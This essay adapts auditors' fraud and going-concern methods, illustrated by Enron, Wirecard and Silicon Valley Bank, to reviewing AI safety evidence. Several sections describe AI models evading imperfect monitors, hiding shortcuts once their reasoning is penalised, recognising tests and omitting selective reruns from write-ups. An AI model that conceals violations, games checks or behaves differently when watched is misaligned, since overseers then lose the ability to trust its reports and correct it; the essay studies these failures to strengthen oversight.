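### Neither trust nor suspicion

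The PCAOB describes professional skepticism in AS 1000 as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence". The international standard, ISA 200, adds that the auditor should be alert to signs of misstatement from error or fraud. The PCAOB first proposed that auditors critically assess all "information related to the audit", but accounting firms found this too broad, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024). The final text covers evidence and other information that auditors obtain to comply with PCAOB rules. For example, an auditor filling in a required form might notice that another firm's reported hours don't fit its share of the work.

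Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, auditors should assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. They must accept that fraud is possible even if they have worked with the company for years and like the people who run it. The alternative to this neutral stance is presumptive doubt, in which an auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise.

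Suppose 1% of companies are committing fraud, and an important contract is missing at half of those companies and at 5% of honest ones. When an auditor finds the contract missing, the chance of fraud rises from 1% to about 9%. The company is still probably honest, so an accusation would be premature, but 9% is far too high to ignore. A neutral auditor would ask the other party to the contract for its copy.

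Applying presumptive doubt to everything would be expensive, because auditors would have to check that ordinary documents are genuine, which they rarely do now. But a neutral auditor may wait for a warning sign that never comes, since people who commit fraud try to hide it. The standards combine the two approaches. Auditors stay neutral about the people they audit, but must presume a risk of fraud in a few places where it is common or easy. That seems a sensible compromise, although auditors often find neutrality hard to maintain.

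### Why fraud differs from error

The PCAOB separates fraud from error by intention. For an auditor, the practical difference is that someone is choosing what the auditor sees.

AS 2401 warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may be ineffective against fraud. Suppose an auditor examines every sale above $1 million. Clerks will make mistakes both above and below that line, but a manager who knows the rule can invent sales of $900,000. A random sample would include some of them, but the manager could then forge an order for each one and get a friendly customer to vouch for it. AS 2401 also warns that several employees may give the same misleading explanation, so an auditor should give less weight to agreement among people who could have coordinated their answers.

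Fraud generally involves three conditions: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to justify it to themselves. It can start without a conspiracy. A manager might see a false figure as an aggressive reading of a complicated rule, or as a temporary fix until sales recover. According to the PCAOB, even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure.

### What auditors must do without waiting for a suspicion

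Auditors start by presuming that revenue carries a risk of fraud, and under AS 2401 an auditor who decides otherwise must record the reasons. To address the risk, the auditor might ask customers to confirm that no side agreement lets them return the goods, or might watch what leaves the warehouse on the last day of the year.

Auditors must also check whether senior managers have overridden the company's controls. They examine journal entries, the individual records that make up the ledger, especially those in rarely used accounts, those made by people who don't normally make them, those in round numbers, and late changes with little explanation. They compare last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether management tends to err in its own favour. They ask for the business purpose of any large, unusual transaction, such as one the company made just before the year end and reversed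 just after.

Auditors don't always do this well. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists common failures that PCAOB staff found. Some auditors never checked that they had a complete set of entries. Others set criteria for suspicious entries and then tested none of the entries that met them.

Auditors should make some of their work hard to predict. They might count inventory on an unexpected date or at an unexpected warehouse. If they suspect fraud in the count, they can open boxes, check whether a stack of goods is hollow, and test whether a drum of perfume contains perfume.

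Before starting, the audit team discusses how someone could falsify the accounts, and records who took part and what they discussed. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022) urges auditors to ask how someone could commit and conceal a fraud, because they may otherwise look only for errors and miss the fraud. Throughout the audit, the team must follow up evidence that contradicts management's account.

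The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, will soon be stricter. The IAASB (2025) has revised it to require a "fraud lens" when auditors assess risks, and has added a section on what to do about suspected fraud. According to the online guide Ciferi, the revision also narrows the grounds for setting aside the presumption of fraud risk in revenue, and requires auditors to consider all the evidence of fraud together near the end of the audit. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, which for a company that reports by calendar year means the 2027 accounts.

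### The developer's management

In a safety review, the developer's managers have the most control over the evidence. AS 2401 lists strong competition, rapid changes in technology and demanding investors among the pressures that can lead to fraud. All three apply to the whole frontier AI industry, which justifies testing for deception but doesn't show that any particular company has deceived anyone.

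Management can mislead without falsifying anything, because it decides what to publish and when. In 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Outsiders had little to examine when the model came out, though a late, thin report does not prove deception.

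People who alter results usually leave traces, such as messages, edited drafts and version histories. Suppose that, the night before publication, an executive tells staff to relabel 30 unauthorised actions as technical failures. The change would resemble a suspicious journal entry because it would be late, badly explained, and made by someone who doesn't normally grade transcripts. A reviewer should therefore get a list of everyone who can change results after a test ends, and examine every change they made.

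### A team short of time

A testing team can produce misleading evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. With a release two days away, an engineer might rerun a test that gave an unfavorable result, sincerely conclude that the first run was faulty, and report only the second. Interviews are more useful here than with a dishonest executive, because people who think they did nothing wrong will often describe what they did. The reviewer can also check whether the team discarded favorable results when those runs had the same faults.

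Teams also damage the evidence by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses errors that Anthropic disclosed. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic accidentally exposed this reasoning to the system that scored the model. The scoring could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

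Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the problem. Those samples would have included at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time, although the checker would have had to know what to look for. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Redwood treats both errors as failures of process, not dishonesty, and praises Anthropic for reporting them. An approver who assumed bad faith would have misread them, as would one who assumed that a well-meaning team had done everything correctly.

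### The AI system that produced the evidence

Training can give an AI system something like a motive to deceive, even though it has no bonus to protect. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which a model earns reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases the model's expected reward whenever the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

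Suppose breaking a rule earns a model 10 points and being caught loses it 50. If the monitor catches 10% of one kind of violation, the average penalty is 5 points, so training encourages that kind. If it catches 30% of another kind, the average penalty is 15 points, so training discourages that kind. The violations that remain will tend to be the ones the monitor is bad at detecting. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive, and that more training can make a model better at evading it.

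This argument is theoretical, and how often it describes real models is an empirical question. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That finding is more reassuring if the testers judged cheating by what the models did than if they relied on what the models wrote about it.

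Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intention, which makes the distinction hard to apply to an AI system. But a reviewer can reject a model's evidence without settling whether the model intended to mislead. Deception by a model also leaves different traces. A model has no unexplained wealth and may have no accomplice, but its developer can keep a complete record of its actions and rerun it thousands of times under changed conditions, which an auditor cannot do with a finance director.

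### When the written reasoning looks cleaner

Reviewers often use a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. In Epoch AI's experiment, for example, the transcripts revealed selective reruns that the models had left out of their write-ups. But training can make written reasoning less informative.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

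The model's solutions gave the opposite impression. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and that the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a good measure of real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the 61% fall in wording suggests.

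This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

If a company docked employees' pay for every mistake they recorded, they would soon record fewer mistakes. An approver should likewise look at a model's actions when its self-reports suddenly improve, and ask whether any part of training could have rewarded it for not reporting mistakes. Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

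The damage may be repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. This made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. A developer using this method would still need to check the reasoning against the model's actions.

### Which procedures carry over

A reviewer can remain neutral about a developer's staff for the same reasons that an auditor can remain neutral about managers. Presumptive doubt is easier to justify for the AI system than for people. An auditor who treats managers as suspects may lose cooperation that the audit needs, but a reviewer doesn't depend on a model's goodwill and can easily rerun tests on it.

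| Audit procedure | Counterpart in a safety review | Does it assume a human deceiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Presume fraud risk in revenue | Presume distortion risk in any result that decides the release | No |
| Test journal entries | Examine dropped runs, changed grades and late edits | Partly: it works on an AI system only if the logs record the system's changes too |
| Compare old estimates with outcomes | Compare the last model's predicted incident rate with the rate after release | No |
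| Make surprise visits | Choose runs and dates without warning | Partly: it surprises staff, but a model may still recognise a test |
| Discuss how fraud could happen | Ask how managers, staff or the AI system could each have produced a falsely good result | No |
| Interview people about pressure and unusual requests | Interview the testing team | Yes |

The team discussion is probably the easiest to adopt. Anthropic (2025) did part of it in a pilot risk report, where it considered separately whether deception could have distorted its evidence about the model's capabilities and about the model's goals. An outside reviewer should also consider whether the developer's managers are being deceptive, which a developer is unlikely to do in its own report.

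Of the auditor's methods, interviews transfer least well to AI, because a model's answer about whether it hid anything is one more output of the system under test. Surprise is also harder to achieve with a model. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that frontier models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in 54–80% of cases. This is another reason to include transcripts of ordinary work, which the reviewer should choose only after the work is finished.

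## Can an opinion on past accounts guide a decision about future risk?

Suppose a reviewer has checked a safety report for errors and deception and found it accurate. Someone could still object that this is little help with a release decision, because financial audits answer a different kind of question. The objection has three premises:

1. An auditor compares accounts with detailed rules that somebody else wrote, and AI safety has no such rules.
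2. Accounts describe a year that is over, while a release decision depends on what a system will do.
3. The figures for a finished year stay the same, while an AI system keeps changing after the review.

Each premise is partly true, but accountants already work in all three situations, with mixed results.

### Who wrote the criteria?

Accounting firms also give opinions on reports other than accounts, such as sustainability reports. The international standard for this work, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires "suitable criteria" for judging the report. These criteria must have five characteristics, and a developer's criteria could lack any of them.

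| Characteristic | What it requires | How a developer's criteria could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information helps readers decide | The criteria cover software tasks, but the model will also handle bank accounts |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could affect the decision | They count unauthorised actions and ignore how serious each one was |
| Reliability | Different reviewers would get reasonably consistent results | They call for "adequate" safeguards without defining the word |
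| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | Staff defined sabotage after reading the transcripts |
| Understandability | Readers can follow the result | They use an internal score that the developer never explains |

An auditor can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from a recognised expert body with an open process. A company may write its own criteria, but the auditor can't presume that these are suitable, and they are unsuitable if the report would mislead its readers. The IAASB says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the readers helped to choose the criteria. If the criteria are unsuitable and the company won't change them, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to do it. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting the work must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean opinion.

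An auditor who checks a developer against its safety framework is using criteria the developer wrote. In the earlier sabotage test, the model scored 21%, just above the 20% at which the developer had promised stronger safeguards. If the developer raised that threshold to 25% before publishing its report, an opinion that it had followed its framework would be accurate but would mislead most of its readers.

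Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves. That would help with neutrality, but two auditors might then reach different verdicts on the same model, and the developer could hire the more lenient one. Criteria from a recognised outside body would be better. As of September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

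Despite the first premise, a reviewer can judge a reported number of unauthorised actions against a written definition, even the developer's own, as long as readers can see the definition. The lack of agreed rules is a much bigger problem for a reviewer who wants to say that the number is low enough. Accounting rules likewise cover how to measure a company's debts, but lenders decide for themselves how much debt is too much.

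### Looking a year ahead

Accounts already contain predictions. The biggest is that the company will stay in business, which accountants call the going-concern assumption. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" about this for up to one year from the date of the accounts. The international standard, ISA 570, requires auditors to look at least twelve months ahead. US managers must also make their own assessment, which covers a year from the day they issue the accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities*.

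The auditor begins with warning signs from the rest of the audit, such as repeated losses, a missed loan payment or the loss of a main customer. If these raise substantial doubt, the auditor examines management's plans to fix the problem, perhaps by borrowing or selling assets, and judges whether they are likely to work. When a plan depends on a forecast, the auditor concentrates on the assumptions that matter most, are most likely to change or don't fit past trends. If substantial doubt remains, the audit report must include a warning.

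The PCAOB adds that auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and that readers shouldn't take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive. This is awkward, because auditors still have to look for serious doubt about the company's survival.

### How often the warnings are right

Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* identified 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among Dutch organisations required to have an audit. Only 62 of them had filed an audit opinion for the year before bankruptcy, and 39 of those (63%) contained no going-concern warning. In Britain, the Audit Reform Lab's *Reward for failure* studied the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022 and found that about three in four of the audit reports from the year before collapse contained no warning. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, replied that the research neglected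 the role of company directors and the government's decision to halt audit reforms. That may be a fair point about blame, but it doesn't change how many companies collapsed without a warning in their audit report.

False alarms are even more common. Dutch auditors gave 2,716 going-concern warnings between 2012 and 2018. Bankruptcy followed within 12 months of the balance sheet date in 20 cases and within 36 months in 213, so about 99% of the warnings were false alarms over 12 months and 92% over 36 months. For the US, *There’s No Place Like Home* cites older studies in which about 90% of companies with a warning did not file for bankruptcy within a year.

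These rates make auditors look worse than they are. Bosman points out that a missed bankruptcy need not be an auditor's error, because the decisive news may have arrived after the opinion. A company may also have deserved its warning but avoided bankruptcy by refinancing its debts. The warnings are still informative. In the Dutch data, bankruptcy within a year followed 0.74% of opinions with a warning and 0.03% of those without one, a ratio of roughly 26 to one. The ratio is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different years and many of the bankrupt companies never filed their last opinion.

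When failures are rare, most warnings will be false alarms, even from a good reviewer. A warning about an AI model could therefore be like the missing contract in the fraud example, which was worth following up even though the company was probably honest. Whether such a warning justifies delaying a release depends on how bad the failure would be and what would be lost by waiting.

The going-concern presumption would be dangerous to copy for AI systems. Companies and auditors assume that a company will survive unless significant information suggests otherwise, and auditors don't have to design tests solely to look for such information. This is defensible for Dutch companies, since there were only 0.31% as many bankruptcies as audits. Nobody has a comparable record for new frontier models, so a reviewer shouldn't start by presuming that they are safe.

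### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG signed its opinion on Silicon Valley Bank without a going-concern warning on February 24, 2023, 14 days before the bank failed (The Irish Times, *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, 2023). The bank failed after depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion within 48 hours.

The bank owned $91.3 billion of securities, mostly government-backed, that it planned to hold until they matured. Because interest rates had risen, their market value was only $76.2 billion, which the bank disclosed. KPMG's lead partner on the audit later argued that the securities carried no credit risk, so the $15.1 billion loss would disappear by the time they matured. This was true as long as the bank never had to sell them early, which depended on whether its depositors stayed.

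The day before signing, KPMG completed a checklist of 64 events and conditions that might threaten the bank's survival, and answered "no" to all of them. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, argues that at least six seemed to apply. They included the falling value of the securities, the unexplained departure of the chief risk officer, and a share price fall of more than 20%. KPMG conceded only the share price item, calling its answer a "documentation error".

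KPMG said that an opinion rests on evidence available up to its date and can't account for unanticipated later events, according to Cyprus Mail's *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023). This is a good defence for not predicting a run in the second week of March, but a weaker one on the bank's vulnerability to a run, which already existed when KPMG signed. Short sellers had been pointing to the loss since January, and the lead partner emailed colleagues a newspaper article about it two days before the opinion.

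Whether KPMG did anything wrong is unsettled. The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG broke auditing standards, and the firm says it complied with them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed investors to pursue a fraud claim against KPMG in *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (2026). They allege that KPMG never properly analysed whether the bank could hold the securities to maturity. At that stage a court must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that they are.

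An AI safety report could have the same weakness. It might correctly give the rate of unauthorised actions in tests, but its forecast for real use might depend on an assumption that nobody examined closely. For example, Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that frontier models adapt their behavior to what they infer about the person they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the person worked at an AI lab. If a model infers that its testers are lab staff, the rate measured in tests may be lower than the rate in real use.

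In Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025), Duke University law professor Jim Cox proposes that auditors list the factors that support a finding that a business is viable, along with any vulnerabilities that could undermine it. This would help with both problems. For Silicon Valley Bank, the list of vulnerabilities could have included many depositors leaving at once. Auditors have a reason to be wary of publishing such a list, because a public warning about a bank can start a run, but someone reviewing an AI system has less reason, since a warning that a model might misbehave is unlikely to make it do so.

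### What accountants say about forecasts

Companies sometimes want an accountant's report on a forecast, for example when raising money. The PCAOB's *AT Section 301* defines a financial forecast as one based on the company's assumptions about the conditions it expects and the actions it expects to take. The accountant therefore reports on those assumptions and doesn't promise that the forecast will come true.

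The international standard for examining forecasts is ISAE 3400. According to BDO's *Examination of Prospective Financial Information*, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from its stated assumptions. The accountant gives only negative assurance that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, meaning a statement that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise, because, BDO says, evidence about the future is speculative. Similarly, Australia's AUASB permits reasonable assurance on historical figures but only limited assurance, which involves less work and a negatively worded conclusion, on the assumptions behind a forecast. US rules, by contrast, allow a positive opinion that the assumptions are reasonable, with a caution that actual results will usually differ.

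In the running example, the corrected figure was 42 unauthorised actions in 10,400 test runs, or 0.40%. If users start a million runs a day, the developer might forecast about 4,000 unauthorised actions a day. A reviewer can vouch for the count of 42 and check the multiplication. But the forecast also assumes that there will be a million runs, that users' tasks resemble the test tasks, and that the model behaves the same way outside tests. The reviewer can compare these assumptions with transcripts of internal use and the record of earlier models, but can't observe future users.

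Limited assurance could become an excuse for weak work, and the IAASB has two rules against that. An auditor who can't get the evidence for reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance for that reason. Similarly, if a developer refuses access to its logs, the reviewer should issue a disclaimer rather than a milder opinion. Limited assurance must also be meaningful, raising readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. If a forecast depends on whether a model recognises its tests, and the reviewer has no good way to check that, the reviewer should give no assurance on the forecast.

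### When findings should expire

Auditors have to consider events between the end of the year and the date of their report. If a customer goes bankrupt in January, its debt was probably already doubtful on December 31, and the company should correct the year-end figure for that debt. If a warehouse burns down in January, the December figures stay the same, but the company may have to disclose the fire. After signing, the auditor has no general duty to keep looking. But if the auditor later learns of something that existed at the time and would have changed the opinion, they may have to make sure that readers stop relying on the opinion.

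An auditor can also update a report. The PCAOB's *AI 15* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") covers cases where a company asks its auditor to reissue a report without the going-concern warning. But an opinion does not lapse when the business changes, because it covers accounts to a fixed date, such as December 31.

An AI review can go out of date much faster. If the developer gives the model access to email a week after the review, the findings are still true of the old system, but people are now using a different one. Brundage and colleagues say some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, do extra reviews after new releases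 or serious incidents, and use software to continuously monitor for changes in the system's behavior or settings.

This seems right, though the conditions will be hard to write. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so a finding that ends with any change may not last a day, while one that ends only with a new model would still stand after the system gained email access. Reasonable conditions might include new weights, new tools or permissions, weaker safeguards, a new type of user, and an incident rate above a stated limit. The developer will usually know about these changes first, so the reviewer needs a way to detect them without relying on the developer's reports.

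The approver should also decide in advance what happens when a finding expires. The developer might have to switch off the new tool until someone has reviewed it, or go back to the previous version. Without such a rule, the system would stay in use and the expiry would have no effect.

### An honest form of words

For the running example, a reviewer who had done enough work could sign something like this:

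> In our opinion, the developer's statement that the model took unauthorised actions in 42 of 10,400 test runs is fair in all material respects, using the developer's own definition of unauthorised actions in Appendix A. The developer forecasts a rate below 0.5% in ordinary use. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assumptions in Appendix B are not a reasonable basis for this forecast. The forecast is most likely to be wrong if users give the model tasks unlike those in the tests, and the actual rate may be materially higher. This opinion covers only the model version, tools and safeguards listed in Appendix C. It expires after six months, or sooner if any of the changes listed there occurs.

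The reviewer gives reasonable assurance about the test results in the first paragraph of the opinion and limited assurance about the forecast in the second. The main danger is that people will remember the confident first sentence and apply it to the whole document. Putting each limit next to the claim it qualifies and leaving out the word "safe" should each help a little. If the reviewer couldn't test a central assumption, they should state that in the second paragraph and give no assurance about the forecast. The approver would then have to treat the forecast as the developer's own view.

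## How did Enron's and Wirecard's auditors come to sign false accounts?

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and the German payments company Wirecard in 2020. Both had published false accounts for years. Arthur Andersen had given clean opinions on Enron's accounts, and EY had done the same for Wirecard's. Andersen had advised on many of the deals that brought Enron down, so it had much of the evidence and judged it badly, whereas EY accepted documents as evidence of €1.9 billion that probably never existed. However, Enron also seems to have hidden things from Andersen, and EY didn't follow up genuine warnings.

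### How Enron kept debt off its balance sheet

Enron did much of the damage through special-purpose entities, separate companies set up for a particular deal. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and a subordinate ran the partnerships behind the worst of them. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), who examined these deals for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*, explain that Enron could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts only if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk.

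Suppose Enron wants to raise $100 million from a power plant it owns. If it borrows the money, its balance sheet shows $100 million of new debt. Suppose instead that a separate entity borrows $97 million from a bank, takes $3 million from an outside investor and buys the plant. Enron now has $100 million in cash and reports no new debt. The rules allowed this if the investor really controlled the entity and could lose the $3 million. If the investor put in only $2 million and the entity borrowed $98 million, Enron would have to report all $98 million as debt.

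Enron failed this test with a partnership called Chewco. In 1997, it needed a buyer for a Californian pension fund's half of a joint investment fund, or it would have to bring the fund's debts into its own accounts. Enron couldn't find an outside investor, so it financed Chewco almost entirely with debt and left both Chewco and the fund out of its accounts anyway. It made a similar mistake in 1999 with LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed. In November 2001, Enron corrected four years of accounts for these two partnerships:

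| Year | Profit first reported | Reduction in profit | Increase in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

The corrections removed about a fifth of the profit Enron had reported over the four years.

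### Hedges that Enron paid for itself

Enron also used the entities to hide losses. It held large investments in other companies and had recorded profits when those investments rose in value. To avoid reporting losses if they fell, it "hedged" them. In a normal hedge, a company pays a financially sound outsider to bear the loss. Enron instead made its hedges with entities it had funded mainly with its own shares.

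Suppose Enron has an investment worth $100 million. It gives an entity $100 million of Enron shares, and the entity promises to make up any fall in the investment's value. Ignoring the outside investor's small stake, this is what can happen:

| | Value of the investment | Value of the entity's Enron shares | What the entity owes Enron | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
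| The investment falls | $60 million | $100 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Enron's shares fall too | $30 million | $50 million | $70 million | $50 million |

In the second row, Enron reports a $40 million loss on the investment and a $40 million gain from the entity, so its profit doesn't change. But the entity can pay only with shares that Enron gave it, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss. In the third row, the entity can't pay what it owes.

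In the last two quarters of 2000, hedging entities called the Raptors provided $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. By early 2001, two of them could no longer pay. Just before the quarter ended, Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by giving the Raptors over $800 million of contracts to receive more Enron stock. Powers and colleagues believe that deals of this kind inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, announced a $544 million charge in October and filed for bankruptcy in December.

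The auditor would have exposed the hedges by asking what each Raptor would use to pay Enron if Enron's own shares fell. The Raptors were very complex, but answering that question required only a list of what each one owned. To catch Chewco as well, the auditor would have had to trace the outside investor's 3% back to its source.

### What Andersen knew

Andersen could easily have asked that question about the hedges. According to Powers and colleagues, the firm was heavily involved in deciding how Enron accounted for almost all of these transactions, and charged $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals alone. Enron's 2001 proxy statement shows that in 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work.

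Andersen also knew that Enron was taking risks with its accounting. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents and found that Andersen had told Enron's directors as early as 1999 that some of the company's practices pushed the limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* describes an Andersen e-mail from February 2001 that suggests concern about how Enron disclosed the partnerships. The e-mail summarises a meeting at which senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, which they did, and mentions that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

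Andersen's own expert, Carl Bass, had objected too. He belonged to the Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. From late 1999, he challenged the accounting for several partnership deals, partly because he thought they had little economic substance. A congressional committee later released e-mails and memos showing that the Houston audit team went ahead anyway, and that some of its memos wrongly recorded Bass's group as agreeing. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took Bass off Enron matters.

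So the firm had a working procedure for catching bad judgments, and the expert appears to have reached the right answer. But the team that depended on the client could overrule the expert and write the record of what the expert had said. Anyone who later read only the file would have thought the specialists had approved.

Andersen also excused errors that it had found. In 1997, Enron reported a profit of $105 million and refused to make $51 million of corrections that Andersen had proposed. Andersen judged the errors immaterial because it compared them with what it considered Enron's normal earnings rather than with 1997's unusually low profit. That argument has some logic, but it let almost half of the year's reported profit depend on a judgment that investors never saw.

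### Andersen's defence

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, admitted to Congress that the firm had been wrong about the LJM1 partnership. He also testified that Enron had withheld a side agreement about the Chewco partnership, which showed that part of the supposed outside investment was not at risk.

If Andersen never saw the evidence about Chewco, that excuses a lot, because Chewco accounts for about four fifths of the $508 million that Enron removed from its profits when it corrected its accounts. LJM1 accounts for the other $103 million. But these figures don't include the Raptors, which did more harm and which Andersen had approved while advising on them.

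Powers and colleagues concluded that the available evidence suggested Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. A senior Andersen partner called their report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The criticism has some merit because Winokur, one of the three investigators, had sat on the board's finance committee during the period, although the other two alone wrote the parts that judged the board. The investigators couldn't compel anyone to talk and saw only some of Andersen's working papers, but Andersen itself was among those who refused to discuss Chewco with them.

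Neal Batson, a more independent investigator appointed in Enron's bankruptcy to examine the company, was also critical. He said that Enron's accountants should be liable for claims against the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

### The shredding

In October 2001, as an SEC inquiry became likely and then began, Andersen managers told the Enron team to follow the firm's document policy, which called for destroying papers not needed for the final audit file. Staff shredded paper and deleted files for more than two weeks and stopped only after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena in November.

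A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict even if the firm honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and the case was not about the quality of its audits. The reversal came too late to help the firm much, because it had stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. Congress had also already passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how the US regulates auditors.

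### Wirecard's profits without cash

Wirecard processed card payments. When a customer pays an online shop by card, a company called an acquirer collects the money from the card network and passes it on to the shop. If the shop fails to deliver and can't refund the customer, the acquirer has to, so it usually holds back some of the shop's money for a while.

Wirecard did this work itself for many shops, but said it had passed others to partner companies, mainly in Asia and the Middle East, which it called third-party acquirers. The main ones were Al Alam, PayEasy and Senjo. The shops it passed on reportedly either sold things like pornography, gambling and health products, which Wirecard didn't want on its own platform, or were in countries where its bank had no licence. Wirecard was supposed to earn money for finding the shops, looking after them and bearing the risk of refunds.

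The German parliament hired a team from the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, led by Martin Wambach, to examine EY's audit files. Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021) explains how these deals could produce profits without cash. Suppose a partner charges a shop €5 in fees and keeps €2 for its own costs. Wirecard records revenue of €5, costs of €2, and €3 that the partner owes it. The partner should pay the €3 after six to nine months under the contract.

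In practice, the two companies often relabelled the €3 as a deposit. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, so the partners were entitled to hold security against them. For some business, such as prepaid subscriptions, the security came to 33% of a year's payments. As long as that business grew quickly, the required security grew too, and the money coming due to Wirecard went towards it. Wirecard could therefore report growing profits while receiving little or no cash.

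Wirecard's financial statements later showed these deposits as money in escrow, which a trustee holds on another party's behalf. By the end of 2019, trustees supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

A lack of cash removes one of the best tests of whether revenue is real, which is whether the customer ever pays. It doesn't prove fraud, since a fast-growing business might need large deposits, but the auditor then needs better evidence of other kinds.

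### What EY accepted instead

EY had studied the arrangement carefully. In March 2016, its team wrote a long memo explaining how the partner business worked. At least five people at EY prepared or approved the memo within four days, including a partner who reviewed the quality of the audit and specialists in accounting rules, but they all relied on the same facts.

Most of those facts came from Wirecard or its partners. Rödl & Partner found that EY had Wirecard's finance chief and head of accounting sign a statement confirming EY's understanding of Wirecard's role. EY staff also visited and questioned the partners. The investigators found no contracts between the partners and the shops or between the partners and their banks, and no correspondence showing that Wirecard looked after the shops.

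EY also noted that the partners were not obliged to keep the money they collected in separate accounts. Wirecard's managers said they asked the partners about the money in meetings to make sure it wasn't being spent, but kept no formal record of these meetings. Year after year, EY wrote the same sentence in its papers, stating that management had identified no liability risks.

Rödl & Partner had only a month, looked only at written files, and gave no verdict on the audits as a whole. EY may have done work it never wrote down. Still, an auditor who visits Al Alam to ask whether its business is real is in the same position as the McKesson & Robbins auditors who received letters from the fake company's fake suppliers.

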